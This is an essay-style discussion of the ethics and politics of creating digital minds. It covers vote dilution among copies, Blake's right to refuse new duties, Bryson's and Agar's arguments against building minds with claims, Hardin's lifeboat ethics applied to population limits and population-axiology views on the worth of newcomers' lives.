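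Splitting one vote among 512 copies may not matter much on the day after copying, since they all want nearly the same things. Ten years later, some may have become nurses and others soldiers, and they may disagree about most issues. They would all have to obey the same laws as people with 512 times their voting power. Wodak (2025), in *Malapportionment*, interprets "one person, one vote" as a principle of rough equality, but 1/512 is not roughly equal to one. Open Borders notes that US senators from large states represent at least ten times as many people as senators from small ones, yet most Americans would be horrified at the idea of giving someone 0.3 of a vote.

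Agreement among the copies also isn't enough to justify the discount. Gelman and his co-authors discuss a measure that weights a district by its net support for the winner, so a district split 51 to 49 counts for 2% of its voters. On that measure, 512 copies who all agree count as 512 voters. Anyone who argues that the copies should share one vote has to appeal to how they came to exist, or to doubt about whether they are separate people.

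Sharing a vote also works badly when the creator is a company. A company has no vote, so its minds would have nothing to share. If they shared the owner's vote, each of a million minds would have almost no vote. Since Shulman and Bostrom propose the rule for duplicates, a party could avoid it by making a million different minds that all supported the party.

In their later list of propositions, Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can manufacture dependable supporters for any cause, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They also suggest that copies made by illegal mass-replication might have less political power than similar minds with a different origin, even though both have the same moral status. This would remove a motive for making the copies, but it would penalize them for their maker's crime. Limits on creation avoid that injustice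 because they apply before anyone exists who could be deprived of a vote.

Shulman and Bostrom also consider protecting humans by creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to preserve human rights and privileges. This too would manufacture votes, for the benefit of humans. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether it is objectionable to engineer minds to consent, and note that a proposal to genetically engineer specific dispositions in children would be controversial. Anyone who objects to a party creating a million loyal voters needs to explain why creating a million voters loyal to humanity would be different. One possible explanation is that voters loyal to humanity would protect a minority's basic rights without giving any faction control over everything else. That would justify engineering support for a short list of rights, but not for whatever humans want.

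### Influence without votes

Digital minds without votes could still influence politics through wealth, labour and persuasion. A firm can spend what its machines earn on lobbying, whether or not the machines have interests. If digital minds can own property, some of that wealth and influence belongs to them instead. Their claims therefore affect who has the influence more than how much of it there is. Humans might prefer a million digital minds with modest savings to one firm that owned everything those minds produced.

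Workers have political power partly because they can refuse to work. If machines replaced most human workers and soldiers, governments would have less reason to fear a general strike or a mutiny, whether the machines were digital minds or tools with no interests. Digital minds might also go on strike. Bostrom and Shulman hold that if an AI can give informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. Digital minds that ran the power grid could use this right to demand the vote by refusing to work, so this part of their influence would come from their claims. Tools might stop working too, but their owners could repair them without negotiating.

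Bostrom and Shulman warn that powerful AIs, or humans who use them, might find people easy to persuade. This risk doesn't depend on AIs having claims of their own, because a machine with no interests could change as many votes as a digital mind with the same abilities. They suggest restricting the use of extreme persuasive abilities at first and giving people "guardian AIs" to help them assess what other AIs tell them.

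Silencing a persuasive tool might infringe its user's rights but wouldn't wrong the tool, whereas a digital mind might have its own claim to free speech. Bostrom and Shulman think this claim would need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, and they compare such a change to campaign finance laws that limit what billionaires and corporations may spend on political speech. Those laws restrict how much influence money can buy without taking away a billionaire's vote or right to speak. A similar law might limit how many people a digital mind could canvass at once, while leaving it as free as anyone else to publish its opinions.

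## New duties placed on existing people

A digital mind would give other people duties even if it had no vote, drew no income and used hardly any electricity. They would have to refrain from torturing it, and perhaps stop anyone who tried. Nobody has such duties towards a machine without interests, so any burden they impose is a claim-based cost. The philosopher Michael Blake has argued that people may refuse new duties even when the burden would be almost nothing. He was writing about migrants, but critics soon asked what his argument implied about babies, who also give existing people new duties.

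### A right to refuse new duties

Blake (2013), in *Immigration, Jurisdiction, and Exclusion*, begins with the fact that border guards carry guns, so a state that turns people away has to justify using force against them. His justification is based on the idea that a state must respect everyone's human rights but must protect and fulfil only the rights of people in its own territory, a distinction that Lamey calls familiar in *The Jurisdiction Argument for Immigration Control*. When a French woman moves to the United States, Americans must help pay for the police who defend her and sit on the juries that try her attackers. They had no such duties while France was protecting her.

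Hidalgo (2014), in *Immigration Restrictions and the Right to Avoid Unwanted Obligations*, sets out Blake's reasoning roughly as follows.

1. People have a right that others not impose new duties on them without their consent.
2. They, or a state acting for them, may normally use force to prevent this.
3. Residents have a duty to protect the human rights of everyone in their territory.
4. A migrant who enters therefore imposes a new duty on them.
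5. So the state may normally use force to keep the migrant out.

Blake says "normally" because he accepts that stronger claims can override the right, such as the claim of a refugee whose own state does not protect her. But on his view, the size of the burden does not matter. Americans could refuse the French woman even if she were a millionaire who paid her taxes and never used a public service. Blake compares her to a burglar who breaks in and tidies the house.

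Blake's main evidence for step 1 is a variation on Judith Jarvis Thomson's story about a sick violinist who can survive only by using a stranger's kidneys. In his version, anyone a violinist touches with a fingertip becomes obliged to support her. One violinist already has a supporter but would rather have you, and Blake thinks she has no right to touch you.

Hidalgo agrees about the violinist but gives a simpler explanation, that we needn't bear a heavy burden for a stranger who doesn't need our help. This doesn't give us a right to refuse light burdens. Lamey makes a similar point about the tidy burglar, who imposes a heavy burden after all by taking away the owner's privacy and sense of security.

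### Migrants and babies

Brezger and Cassee (2016), in *Debate*, ask whether arguments like Blake's would also let a state exclude newborns. A baby born in Ohio gives Americans the same duties as the woman from France does, also without their consent. Meijers (2022), in *Migrants by plane and migrants by stork*, reports that the Netherlands gains roughly 170,000 citizens a year by birth and 35,000 from abroad, while Japan gains about 840,000 by birth and 8,000 from abroad.

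Blake answers that his friends' right to control their own bodies outweighs his right to avoid duties to their children. Hidalgo replies that this explains only why nobody may stop them from having children. Suppose Rebecca has a child who grows up to benefit some people and makes nobody worse off. If step 1 is true, Rebecca has infringed the rights of all her fellow citizens, even if she had a good enough reason. Hidalgo finds this implausible. Meijers adds that even if a state may not prevent a birth, it doesn't follow that the state must make the baby a citizen.

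Carnes (2018), in *The Right to Exclude Immigrants Does Not Imply the Right to Exclude Newcomers by Birth*, tries to justify treating babies and immigrants differently. Excluding a baby would seriously harm its parents, who are already members of the society and for whom raising a family may be central to a good life. Most migrants have no member whose interests support their admission in this way. Carnes accepts that the state may exclude a baby if the parents agree and another country will take it, which he compares to international adoption.

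Meijers thinks the comparison fails. On Carnes's view, an unwanted baby has no claim on the country where he was born, but a wanted baby born there does. An older or disabled child whom nobody abroad would adopt would also have no claim on any particular state. We find international adoption acceptable partly because states set high standards for it, and Meijers suspects they set them because they already owe something special to the children born on their territory.

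Other replies are based on the baby's situation. One is that a newborn doesn't yet belong to a state, whereas most migrants do. Meijers answers that this entitles the baby only to citizenship somewhere, and that a state could in principle pay nurses in a poorer country to raise the child. Luara Ferracioli, in *Citizenship for Children* (2018), defends both excluding migrants and including children. According to Meijers, she argues that children need parents and a state to work together to make decisions for them. He objects that this assumes the child may stay, which is the point in dispute.

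### Babies and digital minds

The replies that appeal to parents mostly fail to protect digital minds. A firm that makes one does not use anyone's body, and it would not suffer as parents do if the state refused to recognise what it had made. A widow who loved a digital companion, or a digital mind that wanted to live alongside its copy, could complain much as Carnes's parents do. But a mind that a firm made for sale is in John's position, because its creator is happy to hand it over to someone else.

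Ferracioli's reply does not help a copied mind either, since the mind may be as capable of running its own life as any adult. Its statelessness does help, because a new digital mind, like a baby, has no other country protecting it. Blake's right of refusal covers only people whose rights are secure elsewhere, so his argument would not let a country disown a digital mind that already existed within its borders unless another country had agreed to protect it.

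A migrant may have a fiancé or a career waiting across the border, and Lamey points out that turning her away can change the course of her life. A digital mind that has not yet been created has no life to disrupt. Blake's argument would therefore support preventing the creation of digital minds more easily than excluding migrants, provided that people have a right to avoid new duties.

### Whether a duty is a cost

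Hidalgo tests this right with two further cases. An isolated rainforest tribe has children, and a man called Jon breeds several hundred horses and treats them well. Everyone on Earth then has a duty not to harm the children or torture the horses for fun. If step 1 is true, the tribe and Jon have infringed the rights of billions of people, which Hidalgo considers absurd.

It seems absurd because these duties of restraint forbid only things that nobody could have done before. Jon's neighbours couldn't torture his horses until he bred them, so the duty leaves them with every option they used to have. But a duty to aid, such as a duty to feed the horses, would take money that the neighbours could otherwise have spent on themselves.

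Duties of restraint can still burden people when a claimant takes the place of a tool. A shopkeeper can reset, edit or delete an ordinary bookkeeping program whenever she likes. If the program is a digital mind, she may have to ask its permission first. She is then worse off than she would be with the ordinary program, though no worse off than she would be with no program at all.

A newcomer can also arrive on someone else's property. If a stranger copies a digital mind onto your computer while you are asleep, and deleting it would be a killing, you have a duty that you didn't choose and can't easily escape, much like the one the violinist tries to impose. On Hidalgo's account, whether you may refuse to host it depends on how much you need the computer and whether the mind can go elsewhere. If it can move to another machine within the hour, you should probably wait.

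Duties to protect and share usually burden the people who have them, but Lamey argues that newcomers may also lighten other duties. A swimmer gives the lifeguard one more person to watch, but if the swimmer also mends the lifeguard's tower and pays off his debts, the lifeguard is freer than before. Similarly, migrants spread the cost of courts and armies over more people, and they can serve on juries.

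The burden of protecting newcomers can depend on whether existing people let them share the work. Suppose a country of a million people holds one 12-person jury trial a year for every 1,000 residents. That makes 12,000 jury places, or 0.012 per person. If 100,000 newcomers arrive who need trials as often as everyone else and also serve as jurors, the burden stays at 0.012 per person. If the newcomers are digital minds whom the law protects but keeps off juries, the burden rises to 0.0132 per human.

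So any harm in having to respect someone's rights lies in what people must give up to do it, not in the duty itself. Blake wanted an argument that didn't depend on costs, and without step 1 he doesn't have one. An account of money and effort might miss one burden, though. People rarely have trouble telling babies or horses from tools, but if they can't tell digital minds from tools, they may do serious wrongs without knowing it, or spend years being careful with machines that feel nothing.

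### Building nothing that we would owe anything to

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson thinks we should design AI so that these duties never arise. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), she argues that people own robots completely and decide what robots want, so nobody needs to build one whose needs compete with a human's. She says a robot's memory should be backed up elsewhere and its body easy to replace, so that nobody would hesitate to save a person from a fire instead of the robot. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue* (2018), she concludes that we are "obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

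Bryson thinks that treating machines as persons would divert care and resources from humans, and would let manufacturers blame their products for damage the manufacturers caused. A machine also loses nothing if its maker leaves out the capacity to suffer, a choice that parents don't have. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on people having a right to avoid new duties.

Her advice is hard to follow if we don't know which designs produce interests, since a firm trying to build a better tool might accidentally create something with moral claims on people. Backups make it less urgent to rescue a robot from a fire, but they do nothing about any pain it feels in the meantime. Her advice is meant for makers, and is no reason to mistreat a digital mind that already exists, just as the advice not to have a child you can't support is no reason to neglect a child already born.

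### Claims that outrank human claims

Bryson's concern would be stronger if digital minds had claims that took priority over ours. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-patient" for a being with higher moral status than a human. If a super-patient and a human had equally bad headaches and there was only one pill, the super-patient should get it.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues against creating such beings in *Why Is It Possible to Enhance Moral Status and Why Doing So Is Wrong?* (2013). He was writing about people who might enhance their own minds, but his reasoning also applies to software. He sees a progression in moral status from rocks to sentient animals to persons, and no good reason to think it stops with us. We may be unable to imagine what would put a being above us, just as a mouse can't imagine what puts us above mice. Most people think it permissible to use mice in experiments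 that save human lives. If "post-persons" existed, it might be permissible to sacrifice humans for them on the same grounds. Agar thinks nobody has grounds to complain about never having become a post-person, so the people whom post-persons would endanger have good reason to oppose creating them.

Allen Buchanan, whose *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) Agar was answering, thinks moral status has an upper limit. In his view, anyone who can give reasons and answer to other people for their conduct has full status, and being cleverer adds nothing to it. We already believe this about human beings, since we don't think a brilliant physicist has a better claim to a kidney than anyone else. Thomas Douglas gives Agar a different reply, which is also the title of his paper, *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed* (2013).

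Agar's position also need not be special pleading. If post-persons' claims really did outrank ours, it would be right for us to give way to them, but there would be nothing shameful in trying to avoid that situation, just as someone may decline to make a promise because she knows how much she would have to give up to keep it. The argument depends on whether a higher status is possible at all, and Buchanan's view seems closer to what most people believe.

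### Minds that gain more from the same resources

A digital mind could have the same status as a human and still have stronger claims if it were one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, their more polite name for what Robert Nozick called utility monsters. Nozick imagined a creature that gains so much from every sacrifice that utilitarians would have to feed everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom describe several ways in which an individual mind might come closer to this:

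- **Speed.** A mind running thousands of times faster than a brain could live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- **Lasting pleasure.** Hunger and boredom limit human enjoyment, because evolution shaped pleasure to make us reproduce. A designer could relax these limits.
- **Stronger pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, but no single meal improves them nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, and a designed mind could have pleasures to match the pains.
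- **Easy wishes.** If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a mind could want something trivial, such as for at least fourteen stars to exist.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post written for the research group Arb, raises doubts about several of these. A mind that never tired of a pleasure might get stuck repeating it, which would be a poor life if a good one needs a balance of friendship, knowledge and other things. It is also unclear what it means for one being's pleasure to be more intense than another's, and the post's author suspects that every conscious mind's best pleasure may be equally intense. The author also objects to Shulman and Bostrom counting fast reproduction as a way to become a super-beneficiary, because a large population doesn't make any of its members better at turning resources into welfare.

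Even if super-beneficiaries are possible, how much other people lose to one depends on the rule for dividing resources. Suppose 100 humans share 100 units equally, and a human with x units has a welfare of √x. A digital mind then arrives that gets as much welfare from 1 unit as a human gets from 100, so its welfare with x units is √(100x). The table shows how much each human has left of their original 1 unit.

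| Rule for dividing the 100 units | If the newcomer is like a human | If the newcomer is a super-beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Equal resources | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Greatest total welfare | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Equal welfare | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

Maximizing total welfare requires giving the super-beneficiary 100 times the resources of each human. It therefore takes 50 units, and the humans lose about 50 times as much as they would to an ordinary newcomer. If everyone gets equal resources, its efficiency doesn't affect how much the humans lose. If everyone gets equal welfare, the humans lose almost nothing, because the super-beneficiary can live as well as a human on a hundredth of the resources.

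The middle row also depends on how quickly welfare levels off as resources increase. If each doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare for everyone, equal shares produce the most total welfare, no matter how efficient the newcomer is.

Even people who aren't utilitarians may want public aid to go where it helps most, but aid also goes to people with the greatest needs. As the Arb post notes, many countries pay disability benefits, and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. A state could similarly defend giving humans a larger basic income than digital minds on the grounds that humans cost more to keep alive. Super-beneficiaries, digital minds that benefit more from resources than humans do, therefore threaten human shares mainly where aid is allocated by the size of the benefit, and much less where basic needs come first.

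### Fewer claimants, tools or no legal status

People who want to avoid new duties could create fewer digital minds, build tools instead, or create the minds and deny them legal status. Creating fewer would mean fewer minds to protect and share with, and those that exist could still get everything they are owed. Building tools would avoid claim-based costs altogether, if makers could be sure that the tools had no interests.

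Several American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI in advance. An Idaho law of 2022 denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and natural features. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and a Utah law of 2024 forbids public bodies to recognise AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in September 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for damage they cause, but by 2020 it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality.

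These laws make good sense for tools. Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017) that firms could use artificial persons to escape liability, so that victims could sue only a machine that owns nothing. But a legislature can't make a being nonsentient by declaring it so. If a digital mind can suffer, torturing it wrongs it whatever the statute says, just as slaveholders wronged people whom the law treated as property. Everyday law also treats personhood and moral claims separately. A company is a legal person without feelings, and Idaho punishes people for cruelty to dogs even though it denies dogs personhood.

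Denying legal status to digital minds with real claims saves existing people some expense, but only by withholding what those minds are owed. It may also increase the number of such minds, since firms have more reason to make minds they don't have to pay to protect.

AI developers disagree about what to build. In August 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, took a position close to Bryson's: companies should build AI for people and avoid systems that seem to be persons. Anthropic says in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models that it is uncertain whether they have moral status. It had already let some models end abusive conversations, and in November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Both measures are close to duties of restraint, and they require little more of Anthropic than some storage and the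 loss of a few conversations. A duty to keep every model running, or to pay it for its work, would cost far more.

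## Lifeboat ethics and limits on numbers

Most costs of newcomers depend on how many there are. Garrett Hardin made the best-known argument for limiting numbers, using first the example of a pasture and then that of a lifeboat.

### Freedom to breed in a commons

Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, imagined a pasture that any herdsman may use. Suppose ten herdsmen use it and it is already full. One more cow is worth 1 unit to its owner but does 2 units of damage to the grazing, and the ten share that damage equally. The owner gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he adds the cow. Once all ten have done this, each has gained 1 and lost 2, a net loss of 1. A herdsman who holds back while the other nine each add a cow does worse, because he loses 1.8 and gains nothing.

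Hardin thought that in any society that helps to support children, having another child is like adding a cow to a shared pasture. If every family had to live on its own resources, parents who had too many children would bear the consequences themselves, and the public would have no reason to interfere. In a welfare state, the public shares the cost. He concluded that a society can't both let people have as many children as they like and give every child an equal right to shared resources. He wanted society to give up the freedom to breed, through "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected.

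Garrett Hardin didn't think appeals to conscience would limit population growth. People who respond to them have fewer children than people who don't, so if attitudes pass from parents to children, conscience gradually dies out. Human attitudes pass down only loosely, and plenty of people from large families have small ones, but exact copies of a digital mind would inherit all of its attitudes. If 999 digital minds refuse to copy themselves and one other mind and its copies double in number every month, they will outnumber the 999 after ten months.

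The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people who share a pasture often manage it well. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. This rule resembles Parental Provision, since it let villagers add only the animals they could keep. Hardin later accepted that his argument applied only to commons that nobody manages.

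### Fifty people in a boat

A government can limit births only in its own country. Hardin (1974), in *Living on a lifeboat*, drew a harsher conclusion from this. He compared each rich country to a lifeboat holding 50 people, with room for 60, while 100 others swim nearby and ask for a place or for supplies. Taking them all would put 150 people in the boat and drown everyone. Taking ten would leave no margin for a crop disease or a bad winter, and somebody would have to choose the ten. Hardin recommended taking nobody. He granted that this might be unjust and told passengers who felt guilty to give up their own seats.

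His reasoning runs roughly as follows.

1. A rich country can support only so many people, and it needs some spare capacity for emergencies.
2. The people who need help far outnumber the spare places.
3. Food aid doesn't reduce their number, because populations that famine would have cut back keep growing instead.
4. No authority can make the countries that receive help limit their births.
5. Sharing therefore ends in ruin for everyone, including the people who received the help.
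6. So rich countries should send no food aid and admit almost no immigrants.

Hardin compared step 3 to a ratchet. Suppose a country can feed 10 million people in an average year, and its population has reached 12 million when the harvest fails. Without aid, famine reduces the population to about 10 million. With aid, all 12 million survive, and there may be 14 million when the next harvest fails, so each emergency is larger than the last.

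Hardin's lifeboat, taken alone, supports a milder policy than the one he recommended. It has ten spare places, and if choosing ten swimmers is difficult, the passengers can draw lots. They could also fill five places and keep five as a safety margin. Refusing everyone makes sense only if each rescue creates a need for more rescues, so the argument depends mainly on the ratchet. Hardin allowed exceptions where a country controlled the total number of people added each year. A country that permitted 1.5 million births a year could admit 100,000 refugees and permit only 1.4 million births the year after.

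### Killing on a lifeboat

The philosopher Onora O'Neill used the same image to argue for helping the hungry. She published her essay *Lifeboat Earth* (Nell 1975) as Onora Nell and later included it in *Justice Across Boundaries* (O'Neill 2016). Her argument assumes only that people have a right not to be killed unjustifiably. On a well-equipped boat, with enough water for everyone until rescue, a passenger who withholds water from another until she dies has killed her, even if he owns the water. On an under-equipped boat, someone will die whatever the passengers do, so a killing may be unavoidable.

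O'Neill thinks people in rich countries are often like the passenger who owns the water. They invest in poor countries and influence the prices of what those countries sell. If a company's decisions push wages below what families need to keep their babies alive, some babies die as a result. She argues that only people cut off from the world economy could be sure of having no part in such deaths. In her view, the rest of us have a duty to try to prevent and postpone famine deaths, and will bear some of the blame if we do nothing.

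This duty can include limiting population. If the population keeps growing, a well-equipped Earth may become an under-equipped one, and the people who let that happen are to blame for the deaths that nobody can then avoid. O'Neill therefore considers population policies, from mild to draconian, together with policies on how much the rich consume. She would limit population to prevent famine, whereas Hardin would leave famine to do so in countries that don't limit their own numbers.

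The most doubtful step in her argument is from economic harm to killing. Many causes contribute to a baby's death in a poor country, and an investor who makes one of them slightly worse acts less directly than someone who withholds water. But her argument requires only that some of these deaths be killings. If some are, rich countries can't defend themselves by saying they merely declined to rescue strangers.

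Hardin anticipated a similar complaint about how the passengers got their boat. He admitted that most Americans live on land their ancestors stole, but he thought that undoing old thefts would cause so much disorder that the law is right to put a time limit on claims. That may be a reason not to return all the land, but it doesn't show that the passengers owe the swimmers nothing.

Famine is also poor evidence that a country has more people than it can feed. The economist Amartya Sen found in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that Bangladesh had more food per head during its 1974 famine than in the years just before it. Floods had left farm labourers without work while the price of rice rose, so they couldn't buy the food that was there.

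Peter Singer replied to Hardin in *Rich and Poor*, a chapter of his *Practical Ethics*. He accepted that aid would be wrong if it only led to a worse famine later, but he objected to accepting deaths that were certain in order to prevent later deaths that might never happen. He preferred aid that helped slow population growth, and thought donors could refuse aid to governments whose policies would make it useless.

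### What happened to the forecasts

Hardin was writing when many people expected disaster. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich had warned that without population control other programmes could provide only "a stay of execution". Hardin wrote in 1974 that world population was growing by over 2% a year and that growth showed no sign of slowing. The growth rate had already peaked in the 1960s, and it is now below 1%. Women had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population would reach about 10.3 billion in the 2080s and then slowly decline.

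In *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974), Hardin warned that India's population could double from 600 million to 1.2 billion in 28 years, and it did so in about 36 years. But over the same period, India's grain harvest more than doubled, and the average number of children per woman fell from more than five to about two.

He was much further off about the combined population of Colombia, Ecuador, Venezuela, Morocco, Pakistan, Thailand and the Philippines. In his model, it grew by 3.3% a year, from 210 million to 3.54 billion in 87 years. At that rate it would have reached about 1.1 billion by 2024, but the United Nations' estimates for that year add up to about 575 million. In Thailand, births have fallen from about five per woman to little more than one, and deaths now outnumber births.

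Hardin rejected the theory that birth rates fall as countries develop. He pointed out that population growth had sped up in France and Ireland as incomes rose, and that decades of foreign aid had produced no clear example of the effect. He expected growth to slow faster in rich countries than in poor ones. Demographers now have many examples of the effect, and they usually attribute it to some combination of lower child mortality, girls' education, contraception and the cost of raising children in cities. When parents expect their children to survive, they tend to have fewer. So keeping people alive need not ratchet the population upward, although this doesn't prove that food aid helped lower fertility.

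### Nobody in the water

Hardin's swimmers already exist and will drown if nobody takes them in. An uncreated digital mind is in no danger, so refusing to create it is much easier to justify than turning the swimmers away, just as it was easier to justify than Blake's exclusion of migrants. A government would still need a reason that outweighs the creator's liberty, but it wouldn't have to justify leaving anyone to die.

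A mind that is already running is like a passenger already in Hardin's lifeboat. Deleting it to make room would be like throwing that passenger into the sea, which Hardin never proposed. A limit on numbers therefore has to take effect before minds are created. If inspectors find a thousand minds that a firm made in breach of a limit, they can punish the firm, but the minds have as strong a claim to go on living as any others.

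Some digital minds would be like the people in the water in Hardin's lifeboat example. A mind whose host is closing down, and which asks another country for hardware, is in much the same position as a refugee. So is a stored mind that expected someone to restart it, except that it can wait without dying. Suppose, using Hardin's numbers in millions, that a country has hardware for 60 million minds, with 50 million running and 100 million in storage. A government that wanted to restart the stored minds would have a good reason to stop firms from filling the spare places with new ones.

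O'Neill's argument also supports limiting the number of new minds for the sake of those that already exist. A firm that keeps making minds when it can't maintain the ones it has turns a well-equipped boat into an under-equipped one. If some of the minds then had to stop, the firm would be to blame, even if by that time nobody could have kept them all running.

Hardin's failed prediction about births is more plausible for digital minds. Human parents have fewer children as they grow richer partly because each child takes years of their time, whereas copying a mind takes almost no time. A firm that earns more from each mind has more reason to make another, at least until competition drives wages down to running costs. Designers could make minds that had no wish to copy themselves, but firms could still copy them.

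### Thirteen doublings

If a population of one million digital minds doubled every six months, it would reach 8.19 billion after 13 doublings, or six and a half years. That is about the number of humans alive today.

People have never multiplied at anything like this speed. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that farms collectively, had one of the fastest natural increases on record. Joseph Eaton and Albert Mayer, who studied them in the 1950s, reported that they grew from 443 people in 1880 to 8,542 in 1950, doubling about every 16 years. In 1950, women who had finished having children had typically had more than ten. Pregnancy and childhood make it hard for any human population to grow much faster, and few people want ten children.

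| Population | Doubling time | Time for 13 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| United States in 1973, by Hardin's figures | 87 years | 1,131 years |
| World in the 1960s | about 33 years | about 430 years |
| Hutterites, 1880–1950 | about 16 years | about 210 years |
| Digital minds, at the pace of Shiller's median projection for 2030–2050 | about 2.5 years | about 32 years |
| Digital minds in the example | 6 months | 6.5 years |

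The human population grew from one billion in about 1804 to eight billion in 2022. In the example, the number of digital minds passes one billion after five years and eight billion 18 months later. A legislature that began work on a limit when there were a billion minds might easily not finish in time.

Growth in the number of digital minds would still depend on chips, power and money. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2025 that the total computing power of installed Nvidia AI chips, the most widely used kind, was doubling about every ten months. If each mind always needed the same amount of computing, the number of minds would take almost 11 years to double 13 times at that rate. If engineers also halved that amount every year, the number could double about every five and a half months, slightly faster than in the example.

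The cost of hardware could stop the growth earlier. If the hardware for one mind costs $10,000, the thirteenth doubling costs about $41 trillion, more than a third of what the world produces in a year. At $100 per mind, it costs about $410 billion, which large companies and governments could probably afford together. Electricity could also limit growth if each mind used a lot. At 1 kilowatt each, eight billion minds would need about two and a half times the world's present electricity supply.

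### When the boat can grow

A lifeboat has a fixed number of seats, but whoever makes a digital mind can usually pay for another chip to run it on. The new mind then takes no space from anyone else unless it also draws on something shared, such as a power grid, the atmosphere or public funds. Hardin's argument applies to those shared resources, not to computing as such.

Whether capacity can grow also depends on how much time there is to expand it. The supply of chips is nearly fixed over a few months, because a new chip factory takes years to build. New power stations and transmission lines are also slow to build. If demand from digital minds doubles in six months, they and existing users compete for roughly the same supply, like passengers in a lifeboat. Over ten years, manufacturers can build many more factories, so a shortage may justify temporarily slowing the growth in the number of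 digital minds without justifying a permanent limit.

Expansion may still leave little margin. Suppose there is hardware for 60 minds and 50 are running, as in Hardin's boat, and a fifth of the working chips wear out each year. If a war or an earthquake stops the supply of new chips, there is room for only 48 minds after one year. Nobody has to die, since all 50 could run at 96% of their usual speed. After five years there is room for about 20, and the 50 would have to run at about 40% speed or take turns. Slowing down is an alternative to death that people in a lifeboat don't have, but a society that ran its hardware at full capacity would still be risking its minds' lives.

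In the long run, land, energy and matter limit the number of minds, however many factories are built. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion watts of sunlight, enough for 12,000 trillion minds at 10 watts each. A population that started at one million and doubled every six months would exceed this number after 17 years, and its waste heat would probably have made the Earth uninhabitable for humans before then. If the minds could spread through space and capture all the Sun's energy, they would exceed that limit too after about 33 years. Halving the power each mind needs would allow only one more doubling, which takes six months. Growth at this rate must therefore stop within a few decades. If creators stop adding minds while there is still spare hardware, no existing mind has to give up its hardware to a new one.

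## What the newcomer's own good counts for

Even if creating a newcomer makes existing people worse off, that doesn't settle whether anyone should do it, because the newcomer may have a good life. Suppose that creating five digital minds would reduce the welfare of each of ten existing people by 2 units, and that each of the five would have a life worth 10 units. The existing people would lose 20 units in total, and the newcomers' lives would contain 50.

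Under the total view, an outcome is better the more welfare it contains, whoever has it, so creating the five minds is a gain of 30. Under a strict person-affecting view, only effects on people who already exist, or who will exist whatever we choose, can make an outcome better or worse, so creating the minds is a loss of 20. A compromise is to multiply the newcomers' welfare by a weight w between 0 and 1. The result is then 50w − 20, so creating the minds is a gain only if a newcomer's welfare counts for more than 40% as much as an existing person's.

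*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord 2017) sets out several other views. Under the average view, creating the minds is an improvement only if the existing people had less than 6 units each to begin with. Under a critical-level view, a new life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a fixed level, so creating the five minds is an improvement only if that level is below 6.

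The total view implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Digital minds could make it a practical problem. If the ten existing people have 20 units each, the total view favours reducing them all to zero in order to run 1,000 minds at 0.3 units each, because 300 is more than 200.

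### Creating good lives and bad lives

In 1973 Jan Narveson summed up the opposing view: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Governments seem to agree. *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) quotes the philosopher John Broome's point that when we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people saved but ignore the descendants they will have.

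The simplest way to be neutral is to leave newcomers' welfare out of the calculation, as the strict person-affecting view does, but this also ignores their suffering. Suppose ten humans could gain 2 units each by creating five minds whose miserable lives are worth −10 each. The table compares this with the original case. The asymmetric view in the last row counts bad lives in full and gives good lives no weight.

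| | Humans lose 2 each, newcomers' lives are worth 10 | Humans gain 2 each, newcomers' lives are worth −10 |
|---|---|---|
| **Total view** | +30 | −30 |
| **Newcomers' welfare weighted at 0.4** | 0 | 0 |
| **Strict person-affecting view** | −20 | +20 |
| **Asymmetric view** | −20 | −30 |

Under the strict view, humans may create miserable minds whenever they profit from it. The asymmetric view avoids this, but its defenders have to explain why misery is a reason not to create someone when happiness is no reason to create them. Frick does so by comparing procreation with promising. Someone who knows she can't walk her neighbour's dog tomorrow has a reason not to promise to walk it. But being able to walk it would not give her a reason to promise, because she would have a duty to the neighbour only once she had promised.

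Frick thinks our reasons to give people good lives are conditional in the same way. Welfare matters because people matter, so if a person never exists, there is nobody for whom we should regret the missing happiness. We do have a reason to ensure that anyone we create has a life worth living. We can do that by creating someone with such a life or by creating nobody, but not by creating someone bound to have a miserable life. On this account, the 50 units of welfare in the digital minds' lives are no reason to create them, while the humans' loss of 20 is a reason not to.

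Frick published a later version of the argument as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). Bykvist and Campbell, in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry* (2025), criticise the argument but consider it more plausible than earlier accounts. Aaron (2022) argues that the comparison with promises fails, and that we could help people for their own sake and still have a reason to create happy people. It is unclear how many people share the intuition. In a survey by the economist Dean Spears, nearly three-quarters of participants said that there is a reason to create a person just because that person would be happy. Aaron, in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'* (2022), argues that confounding factors invalidate the survey.

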